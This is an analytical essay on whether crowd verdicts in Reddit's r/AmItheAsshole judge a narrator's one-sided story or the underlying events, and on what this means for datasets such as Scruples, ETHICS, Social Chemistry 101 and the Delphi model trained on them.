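# Whether crowd verdicts judge the story as told or the events behind it

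## What a crowd verdict is, and four things it could be judging

r/AmItheAsshole is a forum on the social media site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The photographer Marc Beaulac started it in June 2013, and by August 2026 it had more than 24 million members. Psychologists and computer scientists collect its posts and votes in bulk, and some of them use the votes to teach machines about human moral judgment. The voters did not witness the events. They read an account by one of the parties, and they know it. A vote might therefore be a response to the account, a guess about the events behind it, or an opinion of the person who wrote it, and a dataset stores all of these in the same form.

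### How the forum reaches a result

The forum began with a one-sided story. In *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, Reagle (2025) recounts that Beaulac had to wear a suit to the office. When a colleague in light summer clothes complained of the cold, Beaulac told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning running. Another forum, r/AskReddit, had rejected Beaulac's question about the dispute several times, so Beaulac created a new forum for it. According to a 2020 feature in The Ringer, the only answer was "You're kinda right, I guess."

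The format has changed little. A post's title opens with AITA ("Am I the asshole?") or WIBTA ("Would I be the asshole?"), and the text describes a non-violent conflict in the first person. The poster, here called the narrator, should present both sides and explain why they might be at fault. A judge is a forum member who reads the account and votes on it by putting one of five codes in a comment, usually with reasons. Each vote is a verdict.

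| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The narrator |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict yet |

The right-hand column follows *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) gives NTA a weaker meaning. It told its survey participants only that NTA clears the narrator, which leaves open whether anyone else did wrong.

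Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot tags it with the forum's overall verdict, called a "flair". Sources disagree about how the bot chooses it. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, report that the bot copies the code in the top-scoring comment, where each upvote adds a point and each downvote subtracts one. *The blame game* (2023) and a WHYY public radio piece, *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, describe the same rule. But Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, write that the bot adds up the upvotes of all comments carrying each code. The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose one NTA comment has 900 upvotes, three YTA comments have 400 each, and there are no downvotes. The top-comment rule gives NTA, but the summing rule gives YTA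 by 1,200 to 900. More of the sources support the top-comment rule, and if it is right, one popular comment can decide the flair.

Many participants never state a verdict. In the 6,366 threads that Goglia and colleagues collected, about half the comments contained no code. Readers who only upvote still affect the flair, and they may upvote a comment for its reasoning or wit as much as for its code.

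When a researcher scrapes a verdict, or a tally of verdicts, into a dataset, it becomes a label and usually loses detail. Nguyen and colleagues merge YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH when they need a two-way comparison. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) makes the same merger and excludes posts whose flair is INFO. *The blame game* keeps only YTA and NTA. A typical record on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, pairs a story with ten votes blaming the other party and three blaming nobody, then reduces these to 13 "right" and 0 "wrong". Researchers most readily discard INFO, the only code that lets a judge say the account is too thin to decide on.

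### Why designers of value learners want these verdicts

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their judgments or behaviour. Most methods start from behaviour, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. But people care about much more than their actions can show, so the system has to predict the rest from a small sample. Judgments widen the sample, because someone who has never walked out of a wedding can still say whether someone else was wrong to do it.

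In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), researchers asked people to score the morality of short written actions and used the scores as the reward for an agent choosing among those actions. Forum verdicts could fill the same role on a far larger scale. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues extracted 369,161 posts and 11 million comments, and they list among the forum's advantages that moral evaluations are easy to extract from the comments. AI developers took an early interest in this material. The Scruples dataset consists largely of such posts and their votes, and Nguyen and colleagues mention that Delphi, a research prototype that passes moral judgment on one-line descriptions, was trained partly on material from the forum.

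Realism is the other attraction. Moral psychologists have often relied on invented and rather extreme cases, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Forum posts are about things like in-laws, rent and weddings. Nguyen and colleagues see it as a strength that someone involved in the problem describes it to peers, without an experimenter framing it first.

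That strength also creates the difficulty. When an experimenter invents a trolley problem, the text settles the facts, so judging the text is the same as judging the events. A forum post (if it is honest at all) reports something that happened, and the narrator has a stake in how it sounds, so the two judgments can differ. Anyone who trains a value learner on the verdicts has to choose a target, the quantity that the system should recover from the labels. "What people think is wrong" is an incomplete description of the target because it doesn't specify what people were judging. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures the property it is named for.

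### A birthday dinner

An invented case will serve to separate the possibilities. A woman holds her birthday dinner at seven. Her sibling, the narrator, arrives at nine with no good excuse. In front of the other guests she says, "You have never cared about anyone but yourself." The narrator leaves before the cake, and the next day posts this:

> My sister humiliated me at her own birthday dinner. She told me in front of everybody that I had never cared about anyone but myself. It was completely out of line. I didn't make a scene, I just left before the cake. Now my family is angry with me. AITA?

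Every fact stated in the post is true. The post also contains spin, which is evaluative wording, emphasis or self-justification that favours the narrator without adding facts, such as "humiliated", "completely out of line" and "just". It also contains an omission, a morally relevant fact that the narrator knew and left out, which here is the two hours.

Some notation helps. Let *e* stand for the events of the evening and *n* for the narrator, with everything the narrator knows and wants. From *e*, the narrator produces a text *x*. A judge who has seen only *x* gives a verdict *y*. The order is:

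*e*, *n* → *x* → *y*

Once the text is fixed, the real evening has no further influence on the vote, so P(*y* | *x*, *e*, *n*) = P(*y* | *x*). If the narrator had instead arrived at exactly seven and the insult had been unprovoked, the narrator could still have posted the same text word for word, and the judges would have had no basis for voting differently.

A verdict could be about something other than the text, even though the text is all the judge sees. A radiologist, for example, sees only the film, but the diagnosis is about the bone. The notation describes the information the judge has and leaves open what the judge is trying to assess.

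### Four readings of one vote

Suppose a judge reads the post and votes NTA.

On the face-value reading, the verdict applies to the story as told, including its wording. The judge accepts the description of the event as humiliating as well as the quoted remark, and the vote means that it is acceptable for a guest to go home when their host humiliates them.

In the discounting reading, the judge accepts the facts as stated but ignores the narrator's spin. The judge is then considering only a harsh remark made in front of others and the narrator's decision to leave early. NTA means that the remark alone justified leaving, whatever the narrator called it.

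On the reconstruction reading, the judge votes on what probably happened, including facts the narrator may have omitted. The judge might wonder why a woman would say this at her own party, consider whether there had been an earlier quarrel, and decide that leaving was fair even so. Or the judge might see no sign that the narrator left anything out. In both cases, the vote depends partly on a guess about what happened that evening.

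On the character reading, the verdict is about the kind of person the narrator seems to be, so it doesn't depend on any view about dinners. This narrator, who claims not to have made a scene, struck the judge as patient and decent.

Let *J* be the judge's standard for conduct, which turns a course of events into a vote, and let *C* be the judge's standard for people.

| Reading | What fixes the verdict | A YTA vote on the dinner would mean |
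|---|---|---|
| Face-value | *y* = *J*(*x*) | Even a humiliated guest should stay |
| Discounting | *y* = *J*(facts stated in *x*) | That remark does not excuse leaving |
| Reconstruction | *y* = *J*(best guess at *e*, given *x*) | The narrator probably did something first |
| Character | *y* = *C*(impression of *n*, given *x*) | The narrator seems self-absorbed |

The last column shows why the choice matters. One judge may believe that guests can leave after an unprovoked insult, but vote YTA because they suspect this insult was provoked. Another may also vote YTA, but because they believe guests should sit through insults on a sister's birthday. If a value learner interprets both votes as judgments about walking out, it will infer the opposite of what the first judge believes.

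The sister might then find the thread and mention that the poster was two hours late. Under the face-value or discounting reading, an NTA vote judged the story or its stated facts, and it remains sound as a verdict on those, although the judge might vote differently on the longer version. Under the reconstruction reading, the judge guessed wrongly about what happened that evening if the lateness would have changed the vote. Under the character reading, the omission may itself count against the poster, since hiding the lateness can look worse than having been late.

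Suspicion can also cause the opposite error. If the narrator really did arrive at seven, a judge who votes YTA because "there must be more to this" has blamed an honest person for something that never happened.

We can't tell from most posts which reading is correct. If a narrator tells everything that matters in neutral words and the judge believes it, the story as told, the stated facts and the judge's best guess are the same, so the first three readings predict the same vote. Evidence has to come from cases where these three differ, such as a loaded retelling of the same facts or a missing fact that surfaces later. Different readings may also fit different judges. A thread can include all four kinds of judge, and its flair then combines their votes in proportions that nobody recorded.

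The forum's own language does not make clear what its verdicts judge. Reagle quotes its description as a place to find out "if you were wrong in a real-world argument", which sounds as if verdicts are about events. Under the rules, judges' main task is to "assign blame and pass judgment", but the rules do not specify on what. The forum's name is a question about a type of person, and Yudkin and colleagues warn that this phrasing may push users towards judgments of character, though their follow-up survey supported treating the evaluations as close to moral judgments. Yet the moderators' civility rule is to "attack ideas, not people", according to The Ringer.

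### What a court does with one side's story

US civil courts also have to rule on one-sided accounts, but they separate two questions that the forum combines. A lawsuit begins with the plaintiff's complaint. Before either side has produced evidence, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint would not justify a remedy even if its facts were true. The leading case on how to read the complaint is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009).

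A law firm's commentary, Jones Day's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), divides the Court's method into two steps. The court first separates allegations of fact from conclusions, which it does not presume to be true. It then asks whether the factual allegations "plausibly suggest an entitlement to relief". In the dinner post, the sister's sentence would count as an allegation of fact and "completely out of line" as a conclusion. On the discounting reading, a judge sorts the post in much the same way. The sorting is not always easy, in court or on the forum. The word "humiliated", for example, both reports an effect on the narrator and condemns the sister.

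The resemblance is imperfect because the plausibility step allows some reasoning about what lies behind the stated facts. Iqbal, whom the authorities had detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, accused senior officials of deliberate discrimination and pointed to the detention of thousands of Arab Muslim men. According to FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary*, the majority held that these detentions did not plausibly suggest purposeful discrimination, given who had carried out the attacks. The Court accepted the detentions as fact but still weighed a rival explanation for them. This is only a limited step towards reconstruction, because plausibility requires more than a "sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct but is not a test of probability, as FindLaw notes.

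A trial is held to establish what happened. Both sides present evidence, witnesses face questions from the opposing lawyer, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. A plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can go on with the case but has not yet proved anything against the defendant. The forum has no later stage for testing the facts. The flair goes up after 18 hours, and any inquiry into the events has to happen in the comments or in the judges' heads.

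## Scruples: how forum verdicts became labels for moral learning

The narrator of a forum thread may edit the story after posting it, and the votes appear in comments that also contain arguments, jokes and questions. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, turned six months of these threads, from November 2018 to April 2019, into training data for language models. Their main collection, the Anecdotes, pairs 32,766 stories with 626,714 judgments. To build it, they had to decide which votes to count and which version of each story to keep, and both decisions affect what we can infer about the judges from a label.

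### From thread to record

The posts and comments came from Pushshift, a Reddit archive. The builders wrote rules to remove deleted, very short and moderator-written material. They then used pattern matching to find the five codes in the comments, and spelled-out versions such as "everyone sucks here". If a comment contained two codes, the program took the first, unless a word like "but" or "however" between them suggested a change of mind.

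Lourie and colleagues counted only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, to make the votes more relevant and more independent of one another. The votes are still only partly independent because, as they mention in an appendix, judges can read other people's comments before voting, although the page puts the reply box above them. The rule also means that if a judge asks for more information, gets an answer and then votes further down the thread, the dataset includes the question but not the vote.

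Each comment counts once, however many upvotes it has. For the invented thread with one popular NTA comment and three YTA comments, Scruples would record one vote for the narrator and three against, and label the story AUTHOR, meaning that the author is in the wrong.

The average story has about 19 votes, but the median is eight because a few threads attract thousands. With eight votes, a single judge who misreads the post moves the tally by more than 12 percentage points. In the development portion of the data, voters blamed the other party in 54.4% of individual votes, the author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9%, and everybody in 4.8%. They asked for more information in the remaining 2.1%. That figure is probably a little low, because the program missed 22% of the INFO votes in a hand-checked sample. This was its worst result for any code, though a sample of 625 comments can't have contained many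 INFO votes.

### Votes on a text that has changed

Narrators can edit a post in response to comments, and an edit may admit fault ("OK, I was wrong, I've apologised"). A model trained on that text could get the verdict from the edit rather than from the story, a problem machine learning researchers call data leakage. To prevent it, Lourie and colleagues used the copy of the original post that a bot leaves in the comments, and they discarded any post whose copy they couldn't find.

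The precaution is sensible, but it can separate votes from the facts they were based on. Suppose the birthday dinner post collects 40 NTA votes, and then the narrator adds, "Since people are asking, I was two hours late." The next 40 judges vote YTA. The first 40 read the original post, *x*₀, and the rest read the edited one, *x*₁, but the dataset attaches all 80 votes to *x*₀. The community then appears evenly split, even if everyone would agree about each version of the story.

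This makes the four readings harder to tell apart. The judges who cast the 40 YTA votes had read an admission, but someone who had only the stored record might think they had seen through the narrator's account, as on the reconstruction reading. The same can happen when the narrator adds facts in replies to comments, since the Anecdotes contain only the post. The dataset can't show how often this happens, because the later material is missing from it.

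### The salesperson at the door

Lourie and colleagues introduce their data with a post titled "Closing the door in a salespersons face?" Someone in an insurance company's uniform, carrying flyers, knocks at the narrator's door. The narrator already has insurance, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes the door. A friend thinks this was rude, but the narrator thinks it saved everyone time. All seven votes on the story in the dataset are NTA, and the label is OTHER.

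Lourie and colleagues use the case to show that readers infer what a text implies without saying, for instance that the visit was perhaps unsolicited. This inference is compatible with all four readings, because nobody can follow a story without filling in this much. The judge does add a fact, as in the reconstruction reading, but it is one the narrator would gladly have confirmed, and the post strongly implies it by mentioning door-to-door salespeople. The reconstruction reading differs from the others in that the judge also considers facts the narrator might prefer to hide, such as having asked the company to send someone. The seven identical votes don't show whether anyone considered that.

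The label is also ambiguous. Lourie and colleagues explain OTHER here as the community's view that the salesperson is in the wrong. The judges may have thought so, but they may equally have meant the friend, who is the only person in the story to criticise anybody. Or they may have used NTA in its weaker sense, to clear the narrator without blaming anyone else. This is easy to do, because NTA is the forum's way of answering "no" to "Am I the asshole?" OTHER accounts for more than half of all votes, so the ambiguity could affect a lot of data.

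### What the builders set out to predict

In the task Lourie and colleagues call "Who's in the Wrong?", a model must predict from a title and a text how a community's votes will divide among the five labels. They place the work in descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right or wrong without deciding whether they are correct. A disclaimer in the *Scruples* code repository adds that these norms belong to one community and aren't necessarily the right ones for any particular application.

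For this target, the judges' reasons don't matter. A model that predicts seven NTA votes for the salesperson story succeeds whether the judges believed the narrator, set aside the self-justification or just liked the person. All four readings are compatible with this target, and the labels measure it well apart from the problems with edits and earlier comments.

Elsewhere, though, Lourie and colleagues describe the scores more narrowly, as counts of how many people thought the participant broke a norm. A norm applies to conduct, so a vote must depend on both the judge's standard *J* and some version of what the narrator did. The face-value, discounting and reconstruction readings each supply a version. The character reading fits this description badly, because a judge can dislike a narrator who has broken no norm.

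The distinction also matters when a model fails. To estimate the best possible score, Lourie and colleagues imagined an oracle that is given, for every story *i*, the probability *p*ᵢⱼ that a random judge would choose label *j*. They estimated that the oracle would score 0.707 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. Their best model on that measure, a version of the language model RoBERTa, reached 0.305. They suggest that much of the difficulty lies in understanding complex narratives, but some of it may lie outside the text. The oracle's *p*ᵢ includes whatever effect edits and early comments had on the votes in that thread, whereas a model given only *x*₀ can at best learn E[*p*ᵢ | *x*₀], the average over all the threads that could have followed the same post. The oracle's score may therefore be out of reach for any model that is given only the stored text.

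### Actions without stories

A second dataset, the Dilemmas, leaves out the stories. Titles usually name the narrator's main action, so the builders used a program to shorten them to phrases such as "not offering to pick up my friend". They paired these actions at random and asked five workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, which action in each pair was less ethical. In one of the 10,000 pairs, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

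None of the forum's votes went into these labels. The workers had no narrator to believe or distrust and little spin to resist, but they also lacked facts, such as whether the toddler was screaming or whether the roommate had said a hundred times that they hate parsley. A worker has to imagine a typical case, whereas a judge on the discounting reading would at least have the facts in the post. Titles can also mislead. Lourie and colleagues note that some narrators editorialise or try to be funny in them, and "closing the door in a salesperson's face" sounds ruder than what the narrator then describes.

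RoBERTa did much better here, scoring 0.783 against an estimated maximum of 0.846. Lourie and colleagues conclude that models can learn simple ethical building blocks. Short texts are certainly easier, but it may also help that the workers and the model saw exactly the same words, which wasn't true of the Anecdotes.

### What later projects kept

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark to test what language models know about morality. One part combines about 10,000 short scenarios written by crowd workers with about 11,000 longer ones from the forum. It keeps the forum's votes, but the model has to answer a different question, whether the first-person character clearly should not have acted as described.

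To select clear-cut cases, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on all comments that judged the poster wrong, did the same for "not wrong", and kept a forum post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A single comment with 100 upvotes could therefore qualify a post if no other comment gave a clear judgment. The invented thread, with 1,200 upvotes for YTA and 900 for NTA, would fail with 57% agreement. It would instead qualify for a separate set of contentious cases, which required a split between 40% and 60%.

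Agreement of this kind leaves the choice between readings open, and the filter may even favour successful omissions. As posted, the birthday dinner story might win 97% for the narrator. With the two hours included, it might divide the forum and drop out. A filter for consensus would then keep the misleading version and reject the honest one. (It could also work the other way, if suspicious readers split the vote on the original.)

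Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly assume that the scenario text contains all the essential information. This is harmless for a sentence that a crowd worker made up, because there is nothing else to know, but for a forum post it rules out the reconstruction reading in advance. They kept edited posts out of the test sets to avoid giveaways, but not out of the training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a model trained on this task was sensitive to framing. It gave a 97% probability of clear wrongdoing to a narrator who "converted human bodies into atoms for paperclips". The figure fell to 59% when the narrator had "complied" with a request for as many paperclips as possible, using atoms from human bodies. They treat this as a fault, as would most people. But if forum judges take stories at face value when they vote, a model trained on their labels will learn some sensitivity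 to a narrator's excuses.

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), new annotators wrote norms for situations taken from the forum and other sources. Each norm, or rule of thumb, joins a judgment like "It is okay" to an action. About 30,000 of the situations come from the forum, according to *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022). *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists the other sources as a confessions forum, the advice column *Dear Abby* and a set of five-sentence stories. The 2022 paper gives the forum example "Asking someone at the gym to stop talking to me," which leaves out how the narrator asked and what the other person had been doing, and already casts that person as a nuisance. The 2022 researchers found that most situations had rules supporting only one side, so they wrote opposing rules themselves.

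Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined these materials in the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgments, and trained Delphi on it. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples from the bank that it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the stored judgment 92.8% of the time. Other researchers have since used Delphi's judgments to steer learning agents towards social norms in interactive stories.

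Very little of the forum's voting reached Delphi. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) trace three of Delphi's five source datasets wholly or largely to the forum: Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, which builds on Social Chemistry. Delphi took only the Dilemmas from Scruples. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) does not list Scruples among the bank's sources. For all three datasets, crowd workers judged or wrote about fragments of the original posts, and ETHICS is the only source that could have contributed the forum's own votes.

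Delphi's users can also tell one-sided stories. Someone who types "leaving my sister's dinner because she humiliated me" is again a narrator who can choose the words and leave out the two hours. Delphi bases its answers on labels from annotators who mostly had no narrator to doubt.

### The dispute over Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist judgments. Within days, the website carried a disclaimer.

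Talat and colleagues object to the project itself. They dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, arguing that an answer of "it's wrong" about a new case is a claim about what people ought to do, whatever the training data described. They also complain that Delphi judges "in a vacuum", with no context beyond the snippet, and cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality instead of in text.

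Talat and colleagues' best-known argument is that averaging moral judgments is a category error. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the mean guess in a contest to guess an ox's weight came very close. They argue that morality can't be treated the same way because moral questions have no single verifiable answer. Majorities have approved of slavery, and societies changed their minds through dissent that a system like Delphi does not accommodate.

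The forum complicates this argument. On the reconstruction reading, part of each vote really is a guess about a fact, such as when the narrator arrived. Averaging still doesn't help much. The people at the contest could look at the ox, while the judges have only its owner's description. If *g* is the true lateness, judge *i*'s guess is

*g*ᵢ = *g* + *b* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ε*ᵢ is that judge's own error and *b* is the error that the narrator's account gives to everyone. With more judges the *ε*ᵢ tend to cancel, but the average settles at *g* + *b*.

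In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues addressed several objections, including whether producing moral judgments reinforces norms and whether contradictory opinions can yield a consistent procedure. Their general answer draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed working upwards from people's moral judgments and in 1971 added principles of justice that can overrule widely held beliefs. They present Delphi as a first step in a bottom-up approach that still needs top-down constraints. They concede that Delphi has pervasive biases, but argue that AI systems already make morally loaded decisions without any moral training.

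This is a fair answer to the charge that they equate the majority view with the truth, but it doesn't justify using one-sided stories. Forum verdicts meet neither of the conditions that Rawls set in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) for counting a judgment as evidence: it must follow careful inquiry into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair opportunity to give their side.

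### Where the label changes its meaning

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides a vocabulary for the steps between the thread and the trained model. A construct is something a researcher wants to measure but can't observe directly, and an operationalization is the procedure used to measure it indirectly. For example, some US health systems used the cost of care as a proxy to find the patients with the greatest care needs. But cost also depends on access to care, so Black patients who were as sick as white patients had lower costs, and the systems passed them over.

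If the construct is the wrongness of an act, a forum verdict has a similar weakness. Two people may have done the same thing, and the one who tells it better may get the kinder vote. Storytelling skill has the same role here as access to care had for the patients. Whether it has much effect is an empirical question, which doesn't matter if the construct is only "how this community votes on this text" but does when someone reuses the label as a measure of wrongness.

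| Dataset | What the judges or annotators saw | What the label stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | The post, any edits, other comments | Whom the community considers in the wrong |
| Dilemmas | Two bare actions | Which action is less ethical |
| ETHICS, long scenarios | The post, any edits, other comments | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted so |
| Social Chemistry 101 | A short situation | A norm for that kind of conduct |

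ETHICS makes the biggest shift by treating a vote on one party to a quarrel as a fact about an act. The Dilemmas and Social Chemistry avoid this by collecting new judgments, but they lose the details that made the forum attractive.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, two of which are especially useful here. Content validity requires a measure to capture everything relevant to the construct and nothing else, so votes swayed by charm or wording would count against the ETHICS labels. Discriminant validity requires that the measure not pick up some other construct, most obviously the narrator's character in this case. Nguyen and colleagues found that verdicts in 100,000 threads have no simple relationship to the moral concerns in the stories. This is consistent with votes partly measuring the narrator's character, but also with the fact that moral cases are complicated.

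High accuracy can't settle the matter. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity, which concerns relevant facts outside the measure, from the ability to predict more data of the same kind. Delphi's 92.8% accuracy shows only the ability to predict more data of the same kind. Agreement between datasets is also weak support when they share a source. Jacobs and Wallach note that scores for the risk of reoffending can agree with one another because all of them are based on counting arrests as crimes.

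### The labels in 2025 and 2026

Delphi did not appear in a journal until 2025, when Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. By then researchers had turned to other questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats predicting human verdicts as an early phase of research on morality in language models. The newer studies it covers look at how flexible a model's judgments are, or compare them with those of people in different countries.

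Some 2026 benchmarks still score models against forum verdicts, but other researchers now use only the stories. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label forum posts with the value at stake and the answer that a stronger commitment to it would favour. In a post about refusing to lend a woman money, the value was security. The researchers don't treat these labels as unambiguous ground truth, and had people check 290 of them. The ratings agreed to within one point more than 90% of the time.

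Replacing the voters with a model doesn't remove the validity problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, and the same questions about what a rating measures come up. In the loan example, the human checkers could confirm that security reasonably describes what the post is about, but they couldn't find out whether the woman would have described it that way.

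## How forum judges handle missing facts, second accounts and invented stories

Judges on r/AmItheAsshole know that a narrator may have left something out or made up the whole story, and the forum's rules give them a few ways to act on such doubts. How they use these options, and how they react when another person involved gives an account or a story looks false, offers some evidence of whether they ordinarily vote on the story as told or on the events behind it.

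### What the rules provide for

The narrator is responsible for giving a complete account. The forum's description, quoted in Gordon's *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query*, invites people to describe a conflict and "give us both sides of the story", but nobody checks whether they do.

The rules also require posts to be true. Moderators delete untruthful ones, according to *The blame game*, and members should report any breach of the rules they notice, according to Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole*. The moderators told Gordon that some stories are fake, "probably more than we'd all hope for", but that they remove a post only when they think it is fake "beyond a reasonable doubt". They ask whether the behaviour is too bizarre or too idiotic to believe. Their shorthand is "Would Florida man do it?", after the internet joke about strange crimes in Florida. Eighteen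 volunteers were reviewing about 850 threads a day, or 47 each if they shared the work equally. A plausibility test can catch a preposterous story, but not a believable invention or a true story that leaves out two hours of what happened.

A judge who thinks a post is invented can report it, and one who thinks it is incomplete can vote INFO. No code exists for a judge who thinks the narrator is real but unreliable and would not answer questions honestly. That judge must either let the suspicion affect an ordinary vote or set it aside.

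Marc Beaulac, the forum's founder, thinks readers care about the truth. He told MEL Magazine that most people on Reddit "have no interest in hypothetical situations" and want to get to the bottom of somebody's actual pain. A survey of more than 15,000 forum users in August 2019 gives this only limited support. According to VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides*, 43% came mainly to consider moral scenarios in private and 39% to be entertained, while 2.7% came mainly to help the narrator. Just over half had never posted or commented, so the survey describes the audience better than it describes the people who write verdicts. One respondent enjoyed watching narrators "try to bend a story" in their own favour, so that reader, at least, was comparing the story with some idea of what had really happened.

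### The vote that asks a question

INFO is the code that fits the reconstruction reading best. In their instructions to language models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva reserve it for narrators who never clarify "details that would determine the true judgment". This definition assumes that a true judgment exists and that the post alone may not settle it. A judge who is rating the story exactly as told already has the whole story. (A judge on the discounting reading might still ask, if the post mentions a quarrel without giving any of the facts.)

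INFO rarely wins. Reagle published the forum bot's results for November 1, 2022 to April 3, 2023:

| Result | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | 30,100 | 72% |
| YTA | 6,740 | 16% |
| NAH | 1,990 | 5% |
| ESH | 1,640 | 4% |
| INFO | 995 | 2% |
| Manual | 615 | 1% |

The counts add up to about 42,000, although Reagle gives the total as 45,597. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because INFO is 2.4% of the smaller total and 2.2% of the larger.

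These are final results, so they don't show how many judges asked for more information. Under the top-comment rule that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a thread ends as INFO only if a request for information outscores every other comment. But individual INFO votes are also rare, making up 2.1% of the votes in Scruples, or perhaps 2.7% after correcting for those the program missed. Neither figure includes judges who asked a question without using the INFO code.

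It is tempting to conclude that judges seldom ask because they believe what they read. However, a judge can have serious doubts and still have good reason not to ask. Let *q* be the judge's probability that the narrator was in the wrong. If the judge votes for the likelier side, the chance of error is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Suppose that asking would reveal the truth but has a cost *c*, measured on the same scale as the chance of error, because the judge has to come back later and read the answer. Asking is then worthwhile only if

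min(*q*, 1 − *q*) > *c*

A judge who sees a 20% chance that the narrator provoked the sister, and for whom *c* is 0.3, will vote NTA straight away. A judge who never considered the possibility will do the same. A stranger reading posts for entertainment may find even a small effort too much.

Judges can also fill a gap without noticing it. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), a project on teaching a model to ask useful questions about moral situations, gave crowd workers a one-line situation and a question about it. The workers first judged the situation, then thought of answers that would reverse their judgment and answers that would make them surer of it. In the instructions' example, the situation is "I took the car from my neighbor" and the question is whether the speaker had asked beforehand. People might generally judge this as not OK, but the answer "yes" would reverse the judgment. Anyone who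 condemns the act without asking about permission has therefore assumed there was none. This guess about an unstated fact comes from what usually happens when people take cars and needn't involve distrust of the speaker.

Some forum judges notice gaps that narrators would prefer to hide. A 2020 column from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a common device it calls the "sudden turn", in which the narrator's opponent starts to scream or cry without clear provocation. The columnist often feels that the other person's perspective is missing at that point, and finds commenters perceptive about narrators' choice of words. The sister's outburst in the dinner post is one example of a sudden turn. The column is one reader's impression, but a cue like this could lead a judge to reconstruct events without voting INFO.

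The 72% share for NTA could mean that judges readily believe narrators, or that people tend to post when they are in the right. The share was lower in Nguyen and colleagues' data, at 65% in 2018 and 55% in 2019, although they selected their threads differently. The psychologist Peter Ditto suggested to VICE that people are self-serving but seem to convince many of the forum's readers. His explanation is that people usually excuse their own conduct by their circumstances and blame other people's on personality. A post gives readers the narrator's circumstances, so they come to think as the narrator does. If he is right, the same process should work against the other party, whose circumstances the judges learn only from the narrator.

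### Facts that arrive late

New facts have little time to affect the result. In Reagle's figures, the eventual top comment appeared, on average, 14.5 minutes after the post. Its author also earns a point towards a forum rank, which gives regulars a reason to comment quickly. Readers can promote a later comment if an important fact emerges in the next few hours, but the early comment has a long head start.

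The bot computes the result only once, so nothing that the narrator adds after 18 hours can change it. Goglia and colleagues found that only 1% of users posted another comment with a new code after the result appeared. This figure misses any judges who edited an old comment or changed their minds silently. It also doesn't isolate threads in which the narrator revealed something important. A better study would find posts where the narrator admitted a damaging fact in a reply, then compare the votes before and after the admission, with similar threads as a control.

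One rule requires narrators to accept their judgment and not argue back, so a narrator who wants to correct the record has to be careful. Beaulac wrote the rule, then broke it when posting under pseudonyms. Answering a question is different from arguing, but a narrator who explains at length why the lateness didn't matter may appear to be doing both.

Beaulac nevertheless invites narrators to return and describe how they have changed. The Ringer describes a mother whose 16-year-old daughter, Amy, refused to spend time with an aunt. When the mother tried to force her, Amy burst into tears and said the aunt treated her horribly, but the mother didn't believe her and took away her phone. The forum ruled against the mother, who then listened to Amy properly and, by her fourth update, fully accepted the verdict.

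The judges could fault the mother without guessing what was going on between Amy and her aunt, so the update doesn't prove that they guessed correctly. The mother's own post contained the accusation and the punishment, and a judge could think it wrong to punish a child for such an accusation without first looking into it. On the discounting reading, the judges only had to ignore the mother's confidence that she was right, while on the reconstruction reading they also believed Amy. We would expect the mother's change of heart on either reading.

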